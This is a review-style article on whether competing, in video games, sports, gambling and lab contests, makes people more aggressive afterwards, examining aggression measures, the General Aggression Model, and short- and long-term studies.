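# Does competitive practice make people more aggressive outside the competition?

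## The question and how aggression outside a contest is measured

Psychologists have asked for decades whether regular competition makes people more aggressive in the rest of their lives. Their research covers players of competitive video games, athletes in contact sports, supporters of rival teams, schoolchildren who win prizes by outdoing their classmates, and volunteers who play one another for money in the laboratory. The results matter to parents, schools and sports clubs, and more recently to people who train AI systems by having them compete with one another.

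Three answers are possible. Hostility may carry over, so that someone who practises beating rivals also treats other people more harshly. It may stay inside the contest, as in "bracketed morality", the idea that athletes follow more permissive moral rules during play and drop them afterwards. Or the contest may release hostility and leave people calmer, which is the old idea of catharsis. Each answer could be true for some people and some contests, so the evidence has to come from many settings.

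### Competition, violence and aggression

Competition means striving for something that not everyone involved can have. In the strict case, a zero-sum contest such as a chess match, a cup final or a bet between two people, whatever one side gains the other loses. Much competition is less strict. For example, two restaurants on the same street compete for diners, but together they may draw more diners to the street.

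*Human Aggression* (Anderson and Bushman, 2002) defines aggression as behaviour whose immediate aim is to harm another person, when the aggressor believes that it will do harm and that the target wants to avoid it. This excludes accidents and the pain a dentist causes. A punch that misses still counts, as *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms* (McCarthy and Elson, 2018) points out, because the definition requires intent to harm, not injury. A robber who hurts someone for money and a brawler who simply wants to hurt someone are both aggressive, because the further motive does not matter.

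By this definition, a hard tackle for the ball is not aggression even when it hurts, but a deliberate kick at a rival's ankle is, even when the kicker only wants to win. Angry feelings and a lack of generosity are not aggression either. Anderson and Bushman use "violence" only for aggression intended to cause severe harm, such as death, so a child who pushes another off a tricycle is aggressive but not violent.

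Violence in a video game is a depiction in which nobody is harmed. It often appears with competition, but the two can vary separately. In *The Effect of Video Game Competition and Violence on Aggressive Behavior* (Adachi and Willoughby, 2011), 19 students played four games for ten minutes each and rated them on scales from 1 to 7.

| Game | What the player does | Competitiveness | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|
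| Fuel | Races vehicles against rivals | 5.86 | 1.52 |
| Mortal Kombat versus DC Universe | Fights one opponent hand to hand | 6.32 | 5.37 |
| Left 4 Dead 2 | Shoots charging zombies | 3.18 | 6.42 |
| Marble Blast Ultra | Steers a marble through mazes | 1.36 | 1.00 |

So a car race is far more competitive than fighting zombies alone, and far less violent. The students found the four games about equally difficult and equally fast. Many experiments on violent games don't match the games in this way. *Something Is Rotten in the State of Aggression Research* (Elson, 2014) describes one in which some participants played a Mortal Kombat game and others a dancing game, and the researcher attributed the difference in their hostility to violence. The two games also differ in many other ways, including whether there is an opponent to beat.

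### How far carry-over can reach

Carry-over is a change in behaviour outside a contest that is caused by taking part in it. It can be narrow or broad. After a rough match, an ice-hockey player may shove the same opponent in the car park, pick a fight with someone who resembles that opponent, such as a fan in the other club's shirt, or turn on an unrelated stranger. Over several seasons, he may also develop an aggressive disposition, which is a lasting tendency to threaten and hit people in many situations, including at home and at work.

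Competition could make people more aggressive toward the same opponents, toward people who resemble them, or toward unrelated strangers, or it could give them a lasting aggressive disposition. Evidence for one of these four steps is not evidence for the next. How long aggression lasts is also separate from how many people it affects, since a grudge against one rival can last for years without affecting anyone else, while a burst of temper can be directed at anyone nearby and end within ten minutes. If people in an experiment treat a stranger more harshly just after a game, that is therefore not evidence of a change in disposition.

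### The General Aggression Model

The best-known account of how a contest could have all these effects is the General Aggression Model, in which Anderson and Bushman combined several older, narrower theories. They divide social life into episodes, each a single cycle of a person responding to a situation. Suppose a teenager has just lost an online match when his brother walks in and knocks over a glass.

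The episode begins with inputs from the person and the situation. The personal inputs are traits, attitudes, genetic predispositions and, for some people, a readiness to see hostile intent in whatever others do. The situational inputs here are the frustration of losing and the spilled drink. These inputs change the teenager's internal state through thoughts, feelings such as anger, and bodily arousal. These three also affect one another. Ideas that often occur together are linked in memory, so a game full of shooting can make "hurt" and "revenge" come to mind more easily. Arousal fades slowly, so the teenager may mistake a heart still racing from the match for fury at his brother.

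The teenager then appraises what happened. He first makes a quick, automatic judgement ("he did that on purpose"). If that judgement leaves him dissatisfied, and he has the time and mental capacity, he thinks again, perhaps more than once, and may conclude that it was an accident. He acts on his final judgement, and his brother's response then influences the next episode.

So far the model explains only temporary states. It explains lasting habits through repetition. People store what they learn about social life as knowledge structures. One kind is the script, a remembered sequence of what happens in a situation and how to respond, such as "someone insults me, I hit back". In Anderson and Bushman's account, each rehearsal of a script creates new links between it and other ideas and strengthens the existing links, which makes the script easier to recall. After enough rehearsals, it comes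 to mind easily in many situations, often ones unlike the one where the person learned it, and the person follows it with little deliberate thought. People also come to expect hostility from others in the same way. Since Anderson and Bushman regard personality as, in a real sense, the sum of a person's knowledge structures, a large enough change in scripts is a change of disposition.

The model's weak point when applied to competition is that it is unclear what exactly a player rehearses. A boxer practises hitting but also stopping at the bell, and outside the gym his family, teachers and friends reward quite different behaviour. Elson objects that the model has no rule for which script wins when two compete, and that other people usually punish growing aggression, which ought to reduce it again. He also objects that it doesn't explain how a lesson learned in one setting comes to govern different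 acts in another, such as how watching soldiers fight on a screen could lead to violence within a family. Replying to an earlier version of this criticism, Bushman and Huesmann counted it as an advantage that one learning process covers both real and fictional violence. Elson's objection about fiction is weaker for boxing or rugby, where the blows are real, but his objection about competing scripts still applies fully. The model is thus compatible with both strong carry-over and almost none, and only observing what players rehearse and what they are rewarded for can show which to expect.

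### Instruments

No ethics committee would let researchers provoke a fist fight to measure aggression. According to McCarthy and Elson, the mildest act that everyone would call aggressive is probably about as harsh as the harshest act a laboratory may allow. Researchers have therefore devised substitute tasks in which one participant believes they are doing something mildly unpleasant to another.

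The most common measure is the competitive reaction time task. The participant believes that an opponent sits at another computer. Both must respond as fast as they can when a signal appears, and the winner of each round sends the loser a blast of noise through headphones. Participants set the loudness of the blast and often its length, and researchers take louder and longer blasts as a sign of more aggression. There is no opponent, and a program determines who wins and how loud the incoming blasts are. Taylor's original version, from 1967, used electric shocks. *Toward a More Valid Assessment of Behavioral Aggression* (Lobbestael, Emmerling and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which participants move two sliders from 0 to 10 before each of 25 or 30 rounds. One sets the volume, up to 100 decibels, and the other sets the duration, up to five seconds.

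The hot sauce task, which Lieberman and colleagues introduced in 1999, measures aggression without a contest. Adachi and Willoughby, for example, told participants they were in two unrelated studies, one about eye movements during video games and one about food preferences. After twelve minutes of play and a gap of two to three minutes, each participant received a questionnaire, supposedly from a stranger down the hall, showing that the stranger disliked hot and spicy food. Participants then chose one of four sauces of increasing hotness and poured as much as they liked into a cup, knowing that the stranger would have to consume all of it. The aggression score is the sum of the sauce's hotness and its weight in grams, both converted to a common scale. The task is well suited to showing whether aggression carries over to strangers, because participants gain nothing by serving hotter sauce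 and the stranger is neither an opponent nor anyone connected with the game.

The sauce measure also has weaknesses. People who pour more sauce score somewhat higher on questionnaires about their general aggressiveness. The correlations were 0.25 and 0.30 in two earlier studies and 0.32 among 26 of Adachi and Willoughby's participants, though the last was not statistically significant in so small a sample. But when they wrote, nobody had checked whether people who pour more sauce are also more aggressive outside the laboratory. McCarthy and Elson add that participants may doubt that the stranger has to eat all the sauce, since people can normally refuse food after one bite. Adachi and Willoughby excluded six of their original 48 participants for seeing through the deception or guessing the study's purpose.

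Outside the laboratory, there are broadly three sources of evidence. One is observation, in which researchers watch children in a playground or classroom and count pushes, blows and threats. Observers see real acts against identifiable people, so they can separate hostility toward opponents from hostility toward everyone, but they have to infer intent and they miss whatever happens out of sight. They also have to count acts outside the contest. Adachi and Willoughby describe an experiment in which Anderson and Morrow instead counted the creatures that players killed in Super Mario Brothers, which measures how people play and involves no harm to anyone.

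Self-reports can cover private life and events further in the past. Researchers may ask people how many fights they got into over the past year, or whether they agree with general statements. *Both partners’ negative emotion drives aggression during couples’ conflict* (2024) uses a short form of the popular Buss-Perry questionnaire, which includes "I have threatened people I know" and "I have trouble controlling my temper". Threatening someone is an act of aggression, but a bad temper may never lead to one, so a total score mixes behaviour with feeling. People also forget, and as Lobbestael and colleagues note, they tend to give answers that make them look good.

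Official records, such as arrests, convictions and school suspensions, do not rely on people to report their own behaviour honestly, and they cover acts serious enough for the public to care about. But they leave out unreported acts, and they partly reflect how closely the police or a school watches a given group. They also don't show small changes in everyday unkindness.

### The trouble with the reaction time task

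The reaction time task is itself a contest, which makes it awkward for studying whether aggression carries over outside one. Adachi and Willoughby argue that a participant who chooses a loud blast may simply be trying to win, because a rattled opponent will react more slowly in the next round. This reading is plausible, since Lobbestael and colleagues told their participants that the noise could influence the opponent's performance on the next trial. Some researchers have tried to prevent this tactic by using a visual signal, which noise cannot drown out, but a loud enough blast could still distract the opponent.

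People who come to the task straight from a competitive game go from one contest to another. If they blast harder than people who come from a calm game, they may have become more hostile, or they may still be in a competitive frame of mind and playing to win. Only the increased hostility would be carry-over of aggression. Violent games tend to be more competitive than nonviolent ones, so the same ambiguity affects much of the research on violent games.

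The task also provokes retaliation. Elson, Mohseni and colleagues (2014), in *Press CRTT to measure aggressive behavior*, reanalysed three experiments to see how much participants were only responding to the noise they had just received. In one, the imaginary opponent's settings in the previous round accounted for 39 percent of the variation in the volume participants chose and 32 percent of the variation in duration. In another, the figures were 13 and 16 percent. As McCarthy and Elson observe, participants who want to protest, warn or calm things down can do so only by choosing a noise level. The program does not respond to what they choose.

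Elson and colleagues' main concern was scoring. They found at least 13 ways researchers had turned a participant's settings into an aggression score. Some researchers used only the first round, reasoning that nothing had yet provoked the participant. Some averaged volume over all rounds, or only over rounds that followed a loss. Some multiplied volume by duration, by the square root of duration or by its logarithm. Others counted how often a participant chose a volume of 8 or more. Researchers often didn't explain their choice of score when they published.

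To see whether the choice of score matters, they applied the scores to the same data. In one experiment, 84 people had played either a gory version of a shooting game, with a grenade launcher, or a harmless version, with a toy gun that fired tennis balls. By convention, a difference is statistically significant when its p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the treatment did nothing, is below 0.05. The two groups did not differ significantly in average volume (p = 0.074). Players of the gory version chose very loud blasts more often (p < 0.001), but they also chose very quiet blasts more often (p = 0.002), and the two extremes cancelled out in the average. Depending on the score, a researcher could have reported from the same participants that violent play raises aggression, lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

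The results from the other two data sets were less striking. Among 214 people who had played a role-playing game, none of the 13 scores showed a significant effect of violence, although the p-values ranged from 0.07 to 0.93. Among 76 people who had won or lost a football video game, one of six usable scores was significant.

If a treatment has no effect, each score still has a 5 percent chance of coming out significant. With 13 independent scores, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49 percent. The real scores overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower, but it is still well above the 5 percent that readers assume. The count of 13 was an early one, and by 2016 Elson had found 157 scoring methods in 130 publications, according to Lobbestael and colleagues.

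Researchers who defend the task reply that it has passed a fair number of tests. Lobbestael and colleagues collect evidence that participants' settings are consistent from round to round, rise with provocation and alcohol, and correlate with self-reported aggression, especially recent aggressive acts. Chester and Lasko (2019), in *Validating a Standardized Approach to the Taylor Aggression Paradigm*, fixed one version of the task and registered their plans in advance, so they could not pick a convenient score afterwards. In two samples of 177 and 167 people, scores agreed with other laboratory measures, increased after provocation, and were higher in people with traits usually associated with aggression. Hyatt and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic flexibility in laboratory aggression paradigms*, reported that the link between blasts and personality traits varies only slightly between scoring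 methods.

That last result is consistent with the findings of Elson and colleagues. In their data, a participant's average volume and average duration correlated at about 0.8, so the two measures rank people in much the same order, and either will detect a sizeable difference between a hot-tempered person and a placid one. The effect of a few minutes' play is much smaller, so even a modest disagreement between the scores is enough to change the conclusion. The task may well be useful for comparing personalities but unreliable for detecting the after-effects of a game.

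The evidence is less settled on whether the blasts reflect aggression outside the laboratory. Ferguson and Rueda (2009), in *Examining the validity of the modified Taylor competitive reaction time test*, gave the task to undergraduates, 103 of them in the first of two studies. According to Adachi and Willoughby, neither the intensity nor the duration of the blasts was related to questionnaire measures of general aggressiveness, domestic violence or violent crime. Chester and Lasko had favourable results too, but they found mixed evidence on how well scores match behaviour elsewhere and how well the task separates aggression from other things.

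Defenders of the task have one direct answer to the charge that it measures competitiveness. Lobbestael and colleagues cite studies in which people with a competitive personality did not give louder or longer blasts than others, which makes the charge less likely to be true. But Adachi and Willoughby's worry remains, because it concerns a temporary competitive mood in people who have just been competing, whatever their personality.

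In a statistical analysis of 423 people's noise settings, Lobbestael and colleagues found that the rounds fell into two groups, those before the participant first received a noise and those after. They recommend averaging each group separately. The first average is more useful for studying carry-over, because the opponent has not yet provoked the participant. The 2024 couples study also reduced the choice of scores by letting participants set only the volume, as Elson and colleagues recommend. These changes limit selective scoring and help to separate retaliation from unprovoked noise. The task is still a contest, however, so its results are much more convincing when a measure without a contest, such as the hot sauce task, shows an effect in the same direction.

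### Selection and change within a person

Even a perfect measure of aggression would not show what caused it. If members of a boxing club get into more fights than their neighbours, boxing may have made them aggressive, or aggressive young men may be more inclined to take up boxing. The second explanation is called a selection effect. Anderson and Bushman's model gives a reason to expect one, since people's scripts also influence which situations they seek out or avoid.

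Random assignment deals with selection because the people assigned to play the competitive game and those assigned not to start out alike on average, so a later difference beyond what chance would produce comes from the game. Researchers can't randomly assign children to ten years of rugby, so to study lasting effects they mostly have to follow people who chose their own activities. They can compare players and non-players who were equally aggressive at the start. This removes part of the selection effect, but of two boys with the same score at twelve, one may already be getting more aggressive and the other less.

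A stricter method compares people with themselves. Suppose Ben plays competitive games for ten hours a week on average and gets into four fights a year, while Adam plays for two hours and gets into one. Comparing the two boys suggests that boys who play more also fight more. A within-person comparison tests whether Ben gets into more than his usual four fights in a year when he plays more than his usual ten hours a week. If he does not, play helps predict which boys fight more, but not when they fight more. Anything about Ben that stays the same, such as his genes or early childhood, does not affect this comparison.

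Comparing the same person across years does not rule out other causes that change over time. A new group of friends, for example, could lead Ben to play more and fight more in the same year. Aggression can also increase play, as when fighting gets him thrown off the football team and leaves his evenings free for games, so researchers prefer to measure play first and aggression later. If competition works as slowly as the habit-forming part of the General Aggression Model implies, one year of unusually heavy play may add little to the effect of the previous nine, and a study of yearly changes could miss a real effect.

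### Reading the size of an effect

With enough participants, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of an effect has to be judged separately. Researchers usually express a difference between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out scores are, so that studies using different scales can be compared. Another common measure is the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relation between two things.

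If hours of competitive play correlated at 0.08 with aggression a year later, a person one standard deviation above average in play would be, on average, 0.08 standard deviations above average in aggression. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in aggression associated with variation in play, which is 0.64%.

It can help to translate this into two groups of equal size, heavy players and light players. The difference between their averages, d, follows from the correlation r:

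d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.16 / 0.997 ≈ 0.16 SD

For comparison, a difference of 0.16 SD in the height of adult men is roughly one centimetre. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen heavy player will be more aggressive than a randomly chosen light player about 54.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ. This link is too weak to predict what a particular child will do.

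A small average shift can matter more at the extremes. Of every 1,000 light players, 23 score more than two SD above the light players' average. Under the same assumptions, about 33 of every 1,000 heavy players score above that same level. Across millions of players, the difference is a large number of people. This supports researchers who take small effects seriously, provided that the effect is causal and moves everyone by about the same amount.

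It is hard to show that a correlation this small is causal, because an unmeasured trait could produce it. If impulsiveness, for example, correlated at 0.28 with both play and aggression, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.28 × 0.28, or about 0.08, between them, even if playing had no effect on aggression.

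## What happens in the minutes after competing

A contest could make people more aggressive immediately afterwards in several ways, each leading to different predictions. One is that players may mistake physical arousal for anger, as in the General Aggression Model. A close race excites both winners and losers, so both should be more aggressive afterwards and calm down as their pulse slows.

Under the frustration account, the loser should be more aggressive than the winner. In 1939 Dollard and colleagues defined frustration as an event that blocks someone from reaching a goal, and argued that it always leads to some form of aggression and that all aggression follows from it. Later psychologists softened both claims. Miller noted in 1941 that frustration can prompt other responses too, and in 1989 Berkowitz proposed that a blocked goal makes people inclined to aggression only to the extent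 that it makes them feel bad. In *Sore Losers?*, Breuer, Scharkow and Quandt (2015) apply this to games. Contestants in a zero-sum contest get in each other's way and threaten each other with defeat, so all of them are frustrated to some degree. The loser is frustrated the most, and the obvious target is the opponent who caused it.

Competing may also bring hostile thoughts to mind. Schmierbach (2010) had pairs of people play the shooting game Halo against each other, as a team, or separately against the computer, and then gave them a word-completion task that measures aggressive thoughts. According to Adachi and Willoughby, the people who had played against each other had the most aggressive thoughts and the teammates had the fewest. All of them had played the same violent game, so violent content alone can't explain the difference. Breuer and colleagues add that the result was statistically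 explained by how much the players had planned violent moves, but not by their frustration. But players who have just spent several minutes trying to shoot someone may still be thinking about shooting without wanting to hurt anybody.

### Adachi and Willoughby's two experiments

To test the effect of violence separately from that of competition, Adachi and Willoughby chose two equally competitive games, the violent Conan, in which the player fights with swords and axes, and the nonviolent racing game Fuel. Twenty-one students played each game for 12 minutes. They rated Conan as much more violent (5.14 against 2.05 out of 7) but about as competitive (5.00 against 5.19), and their ratings of difficulty and pace did not differ significantly. The students then prepared sauce for a stranger in the hot sauce task.

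The Conan players scored 0.09 and the Fuel players −0.09 on a scale where 0 is the average. After Adachi and Willoughby adjusted for sex and gaming experience, the estimated effect of the game was zero. Men scored higher than women (0.40 against −0.59), so the measure could detect at least a large difference in a group of this size.

Adachi and Willoughby concluded that violent content alone does not raise aggression. They argued that a bigger sample would not have changed the result because the estimated effect was zero, but with 21 people in each group, that estimate has a margin of error of about 0.6 SD in either direction. The experiment could easily have missed an effect of 0.43 SD, which Hilgard (2019), in *Null Effects of Game Violence, Game Difficulty, and 2D:4D Digit Ratio*, cites as the average effect of violent games in an earlier pooling of many experiments.

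It is also possible that neither game raised aggression. Adachi and Willoughby counter that both groups chose hotter sauce than the players of a violent game in an earlier experiment by Barlett and colleagues. This is weak evidence because the two experiments tested different students in different laboratories.

In the second experiment, Adachi and Willoughby varied competitiveness and violence separately, using the four games described earlier. Sixty students took part, 15 per game. The procedure was the same, except that they also recorded each student's heart rate during five minutes of rest and then during play.

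| Game | Type | Hot sauce score | Heart rate at rest | Heart rate in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortal Kombat versus DC Universe | Competitive, violent | 0.90 | 74.9 | 86.4 |
| Fuel | Competitive, nonviolent | 0.79 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| Left 4 Dead 2 | Less competitive, violent | −0.78 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Marble Blast Ultra | Not competitive, nonviolent | −0.91 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Players of the two competitive games served a stranger significantly more or hotter sauce than players of the other two. Whether the game was violent made no significant difference within either pair. Students who had played the car-racing game served more or hotter sauce than students who had played the zombie-shooting game.

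The difference between the pairs, about 1.7 points, is very large. The score adds two standardised quantities, so one standard deviation is probably between 1.4 and 2 points. The difference is therefore roughly one standard deviation, more than twice the pooled estimate for violent games. In small experiments, only large differences reach statistical significance, so significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect. The real effect of 12 minutes of competition is probably much smaller.

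The heart-rate results only partly fit the arousal explanation. As it predicts, heart rate rose significantly in the two competitive games and in neither of the others. But Mortal Kombat raised it by more than 11 beats a minute and Fuel by only two, and the players of both games served nearly the same amount of sauce. If arousal were the main cause, the Mortal Kombat players should have served much more. Adachi and Willoughby do not report whether the students whose heart rates rose most also served the most sauce.

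The biggest weakness is that each condition used a different game. Fuel and Mortal Kombat share other features that the zombie and marble games may lack, such as short rounds with a clear winner, any of which could explain the result. The 19 students in the pilot study rated the games' difficulty between 3.63 and 4.68, and with so few raters, this one-point gap was not statistically significant. Hilgard argues that pilot samples this small can't establish that games are equivalent. The ratings in the main experiment were closer together, between 3.27 and 3.67.

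Adachi also ran the first experiment's sessions in person, and the second experiment followed the same procedure, so the experimenter who handed out the sauces presumably knew which game each student had played. Neither experiment included a group that played no game. The marble game may have calmed its players, in which case competition raised aggression by less than the difference between the groups.

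### Varying competition within one game

*Short-Term Effects of Competitive Video Games on Aggression* (Sun, Hao and Liu, 2023) avoided the mismatch between games by using two modes of one racing game, QQ Speed. Nineteen Chinese students raced against five computer-controlled drivers, and 16 drove alone to complete a series of levels. The students rated the modes differently only on competitiveness. Afterwards they did a version of the hot sauce task that used chili powder. The racers chose an average of 2.95 on a five-step scale and the solo drivers chose 1.88, a difference of about 1.1 SD.

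Before the chili task, the students had to pick out aggressive words among neutral ones while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The racers recognised the aggressive words faster, in 517 milliseconds on average against 575. These words also produced a larger P300 in the racers, a voltage change about 300 milliseconds after seeing something, whose size researchers treat as a sign of attention. The two groups did not differ significantly for neutral words. In a statistical model, the P300 accounted for about a third of the link between racing and the chili choice, which fits the idea that competition increases aggression partly by prompting hostile thoughts. But Sun and colleagues only measured the P300, so something else, such as irritation, could have produced both the brain response and the chili choice.

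The two groups differed in pay as well as competition, since the solo drivers received a flat 50 yuan while the racers' pay depended on their rank. The article is also inconsistent about playing time, giving 15 minutes for both groups in one place but describing three competitive rounds of 15 minutes each in another. The experimenters knew who had played which mode, and with 35 people the study had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was close to one standard deviation. The result agrees with Adachi and Willoughby's, but the study has some of the same weaknesses as theirs.

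Dowsett and Jackson (2019) had 64 people play one of four versions of a game, competitive or not and violent or not. Competition made the players feel angrier but violence did not, and those who lost in the competitive versions felt angriest. Neither competition nor violence changed their behaviour in the reaction time task. Dowsett and Jackson suggest that the task is a poor measure of aggression, or that the anger faded during the delay before it. The sample may also have been too small, because with 32 people in the competitive versions and 32 in the others, a real effect of 0.43 SD would fail to reach significance about six times in ten. The experiment is therefore better evidence that competition makes people feel angry than that it doesn't affect their behaviour.

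*Is It Only the Violence?* (Hawk and Ridge, 2021) tested 408 people, far more than any of these experiments. Participants played a violent or nonviolent game that was either easy or difficult. Some competed against another player and won, some competed and lost, and the rest did not compete. People who had competed were significantly more aggressive than people who had not, whether they had won or lost. Neither the game's violence nor its difficulty made a significant difference.

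This is the best support for Adachi and Willoughby's main conclusion, since a sample of 408 is much less likely to produce a large difference by chance. It also counts against the simplest version of the frustration account, in which losing makes people aggressive. A broader version could still be right, because winners also had an opponent in their way for most of the game.

*Competitive Video Game Exposure Increases Aggression Through Impulsivity in Chinese Adolescents* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested whether impulsivity, the tendency to act without thinking ahead, explains why competitive play is linked to aggression. It combined a one-time survey, an experiment and a study that followed adolescents over time, with 2,919 participants in all and average ages between about 14 and 15. Competitive play was linked to more aggression and more impulsivity in all three. Impulsivity accounted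 statistically for at least part of the link between competitive play and aggression in the survey and the long-term study, but not in the experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest that the experiment may have differed because of the type of aggression they measured. It could also be that impulsivity matters only after months of play, while aggression in the first few minutes comes mostly from arousal or hostile thoughts. The experiment does extend the short-term effect to teenagers, whom Adachi and Willoughby had expected to be more susceptible than adults because their self-control is still developing.

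### Evidence that violence matters more

Anderson and Carnagey (2009), by contrast, found more aggression after violent sports games than after equally competitive nonviolent ones. Adachi and Willoughby reply that players also rated the violent games as harder and faster, so violence may not have caused the difference.

In Hollingdale and Greitemeyer's *The Effect of Online Violent Video Games on Levels of Aggression* (2014), people who had played the shooting game Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 served a stranger an average of 16.1 grams of chili sauce, compared with 9.1 grams for people who had played the much gentler LittleBigPlanet 2. Whether they played online or offline made no significant difference. But the two games were not matched on competitiveness, and a shooting game is full of armed opponents, so the difference could come from violence, competition or both.

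Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Violent or competitive?*, found that violence had a larger effect than competition. They gave 90 adolescents violent and competitive material as a text, a video or a game, and then asked how spicy they would make someone else's meal on a scale from 1 to 7. The average answer was 3.82 after violent material and 2.85 after competitive material.

Most of the competitive material involved no contest. The text described a father who belittled his daughter by comparing her with others and, in the violent version, beat her. The adolescents who read it had nothing to win or lose. Only the games are relevant to competitive play. The averages were 3.13 after Plants vs. Zombies and 2.63 after multiplayer Tetris, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Chen and colleagues do not report a separate test of this gap, and the two games also differ in many other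 ways.

There was no neutral condition either, so we can't tell whether Tetris raised aggression, lowered it or had no effect. The sauce question was hypothetical. A second study, which had 32 students and used only texts, reports three group averages above 7 on a scale that the article says stops at 7. This is not good evidence about the after-effects of competing, though a violent story may well provoke more hostile answers than a story about unfair comparisons.

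Hilgard and four colleagues ran a much better test of the effect of violence. They modified the shooting game Doom II so that the violence could change while the play stayed the same. In one version, the player killed aliens, which exploded in gore. In the other, the player aimed a device like a remote control at lost, silly-looking aliens to send them home. Each version had a hard form, in which the aliens fought back, and an easy form, in which they walked slowly towards the player and never attacked.

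Each participant, a male student, wrote a short essay on abortion that another student would supposedly judge, then played one version for 15 minutes. He then read the judge's verdict, which gave the essay terrible marks and called it the stupidest thing the judge had ever read. Finally, he chose how long, from 0 to 80 seconds, the judge would have to hold a fist in painfully cold water. The researchers could score this measure in only one way, which avoids the main problem with the noise blasts.

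Among the 275 men in the analysis, violence raised the assigned time by 0.11 SD and difficulty raised it by 0.10 SD, but neither effect was statistically significant. The margin of error for violence runs from −0.13 to 0.35 SD, which excludes the earlier pooled estimate of 0.43 SD. The data were about 14 times as likely if violence had no effect as if it had an effect of about 0.43 SD. Defenders of the violence hypothesis have since offered a lower estimate of 0.30 SD. The data were only twice as likely with no effect as with an effect of that size, so a small effect of violence remains possible.

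Hilgard's measure picked up reactions to provocation, as men who were more annoyed by the insult assigned longer times, with a correlation of 0.33. But 29 percent of the men chose the full 80 seconds, so a game could not have made them choose a longer time. The researchers also excluded 114 men who had guessed that the study was about games and aggression. And everyone read the insult just before choosing, which could have masked a weak after-effect of the game.

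The experiment provides little evidence about competition itself, because Hilgard did not vary it and nobody played against another person. The null result for violence fits Adachi and Willoughby's first experiment, and it makes violence a less likely explanation for the differences in their second.

### Losing and feeling incompetent

Breuer and colleagues trained an assistant at the football game FIFA World Cup 2010 so that they could control who won. He played a ten-minute match against each of 76 people, beating some and losing to others. He was friendly to half of them and taunted the rest, for example by saying "Nice pass!" when a pass went wrong. The players then chose the length of noise blasts for him, from one to nine seconds. Breuer and colleagues counted only each player's first choice.

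The losers chose blasts lasting 3.3 seconds on average and the winners 2.4, a difference of nearly half a standard deviation. The taunts had no significant effect, perhaps because they were mild. Losing made people angrier, more ashamed and above all more frustrated, and these feelings statistically accounted for the longer blasts, as Berkowitz's version of the frustration account predicts. The evidence that losing led to longer blasts through these feelings is weak, because the confidence interval for that indirect effect only just excludes zero.

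The main result is also fragile, because it depends on using the first blast to score the noise, though that is a sensible choice. The study appears to be the football experiment that Elson and colleagues reanalysed, in which only one of six ways of scoring the noise gave a significant result.

Hawk and Ridge's larger experiment is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of losing. If their groups were equal in size, about 136 people won and 136 lost, enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation more than 95 percent of the time. Losing may have a smaller effect than Breuer and colleagues found, or it may matter mainly when the loser can punish the winner. Losing does seem to make people feel worse, since Dowsett and Jackson also found more anger among losers, but the evidence that it makes them act more aggressively is weak.

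People can also feel defeated without an opponent. Przybylski, Deci and colleagues (2014), in *Competence-Impeding Electronic Games and Players’ Aggressive Feelings, Thoughts, and Behaviors*, argue that games cause aggression when they stop players from feeling competent. In seven studies, players who were made to feel less capable had more aggressive feelings and thoughts and were more likely to behave aggressively. Scientific American reported that the studies involved 600 players and that badly designed or overly hard games left people at least as angry as violent ones did. Richard Ryan, one of the researchers, said in the University of Rochester's *Aggressive Behavior Linked to Players’ Experiences* that the effects held whether or not the games were violent. Williams (2005), in *High Scores*, had already found that frustration with a game may make people at least as angry as violent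 content does, and that the two together produced the most anger.

This seems to conflict with Hilgard's finding that a harder game did not make people more aggressive, but the two may involve different experiences. Hilgard's hard version was a fair fight in which players who took too many hits had to restart the level. Przybylski and colleagues' manipulations included frustrating controls. A person can enjoy a difficult opponent and still be furious with an unresponsive controller. If this difference explains the results, a hard match against a fair rival should cause less anger than one in which the player feels helpless, for instance against a far stronger opponent or under a biased referee.

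Competition could raise aggression through frustration in two ways. A rival can block the player's goal, or the player can feel incompetent, which can happen without a rival, as with a badly designed puzzle. Feeling incompetent is unlikely to explain Adachi and Willoughby's results, since their players found the four games about equally difficult.

### How long the effect lasts, and who is the target

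All the experimental results concern the period just after play. Adachi and Willoughby measured aggression after two to three minutes because Barlett and colleagues had found that the effect of a violent game lasts five to ten minutes. The effect of competition could fade faster or more slowly.

Sun and colleagues' experiment suggests that the effect can last a little longer. Their word task had 300 trials, each lasting about 2.5 to 3 seconds, so the students chose the chili powder roughly 15 minutes after they stopped playing. But the task also showed them an aggressive word every few trials, which may have sustained hostile thoughts. To find out how quickly the effect fades, researchers would have to test separate groups of players at different intervals after the same contest.

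The target of the aggression also varies between experiments. The students in Adachi and Willoughby's experiment, and in Sun and colleagues', treated an unrelated stranger more harshly, although they had competed only against computer-controlled opponents and had no human rival to resent. If the effect is real, it is brief but extends to people who had no part in the competition. Breuer and colleagues' losers punished the person who had just beaten them, which could be no more than a grudge. Breuer and colleagues recommend repeating their experiment with a different target, to see whether losing also makes people harsher towards someone uninvolved in the defeat.

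## Months and years of competitive and violent video games

The experiments on single matches could not detect a lasting change in disposition, which the General Aggression Model predicts will build up over months and years of rehearsal. Researchers have tested this prediction mainly by surveying the same young people repeatedly, and occasionally by assigning adults to play for weeks. Most of these studies concern violent games, and only a few have measured competition separately.

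### Competitive play over several years

Adachi and Willoughby (2013), in *Demolishing the Competition*, surveyed 1,492 students every year from grade 9 to grade 12 about their video games, gambling and aggressive behaviour. They wanted to know whether competitive play leads to aggression, whether aggressive students take up competitive play, or both. The usual way to separate these possibilities is to predict each year's answers from those of the year before:

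aggression next year = a × aggression now + b × competitive play now + other influences

competitive play next year = p × competitive play now + c × aggression now + other influences

If b is positive, students who play competitive games more are later more aggressive than students who started out equally aggressive but played less. If c is positive, aggressive students later play competitive games more than less aggressive students who started out playing them just as much. Adachi and Willoughby found that both were positive.

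They found the same two-way pattern for competitive gambling. Gambling involves rivals and losses but doesn't depict violence, so this result suggests that competitive activities can be linked to later aggression even without violent content. It is weaker evidence that competition causes the aggression, because teenagers who gamble may be more impulsive than their classmates or have rougher friends, and either could make them more aggressive as they get older.

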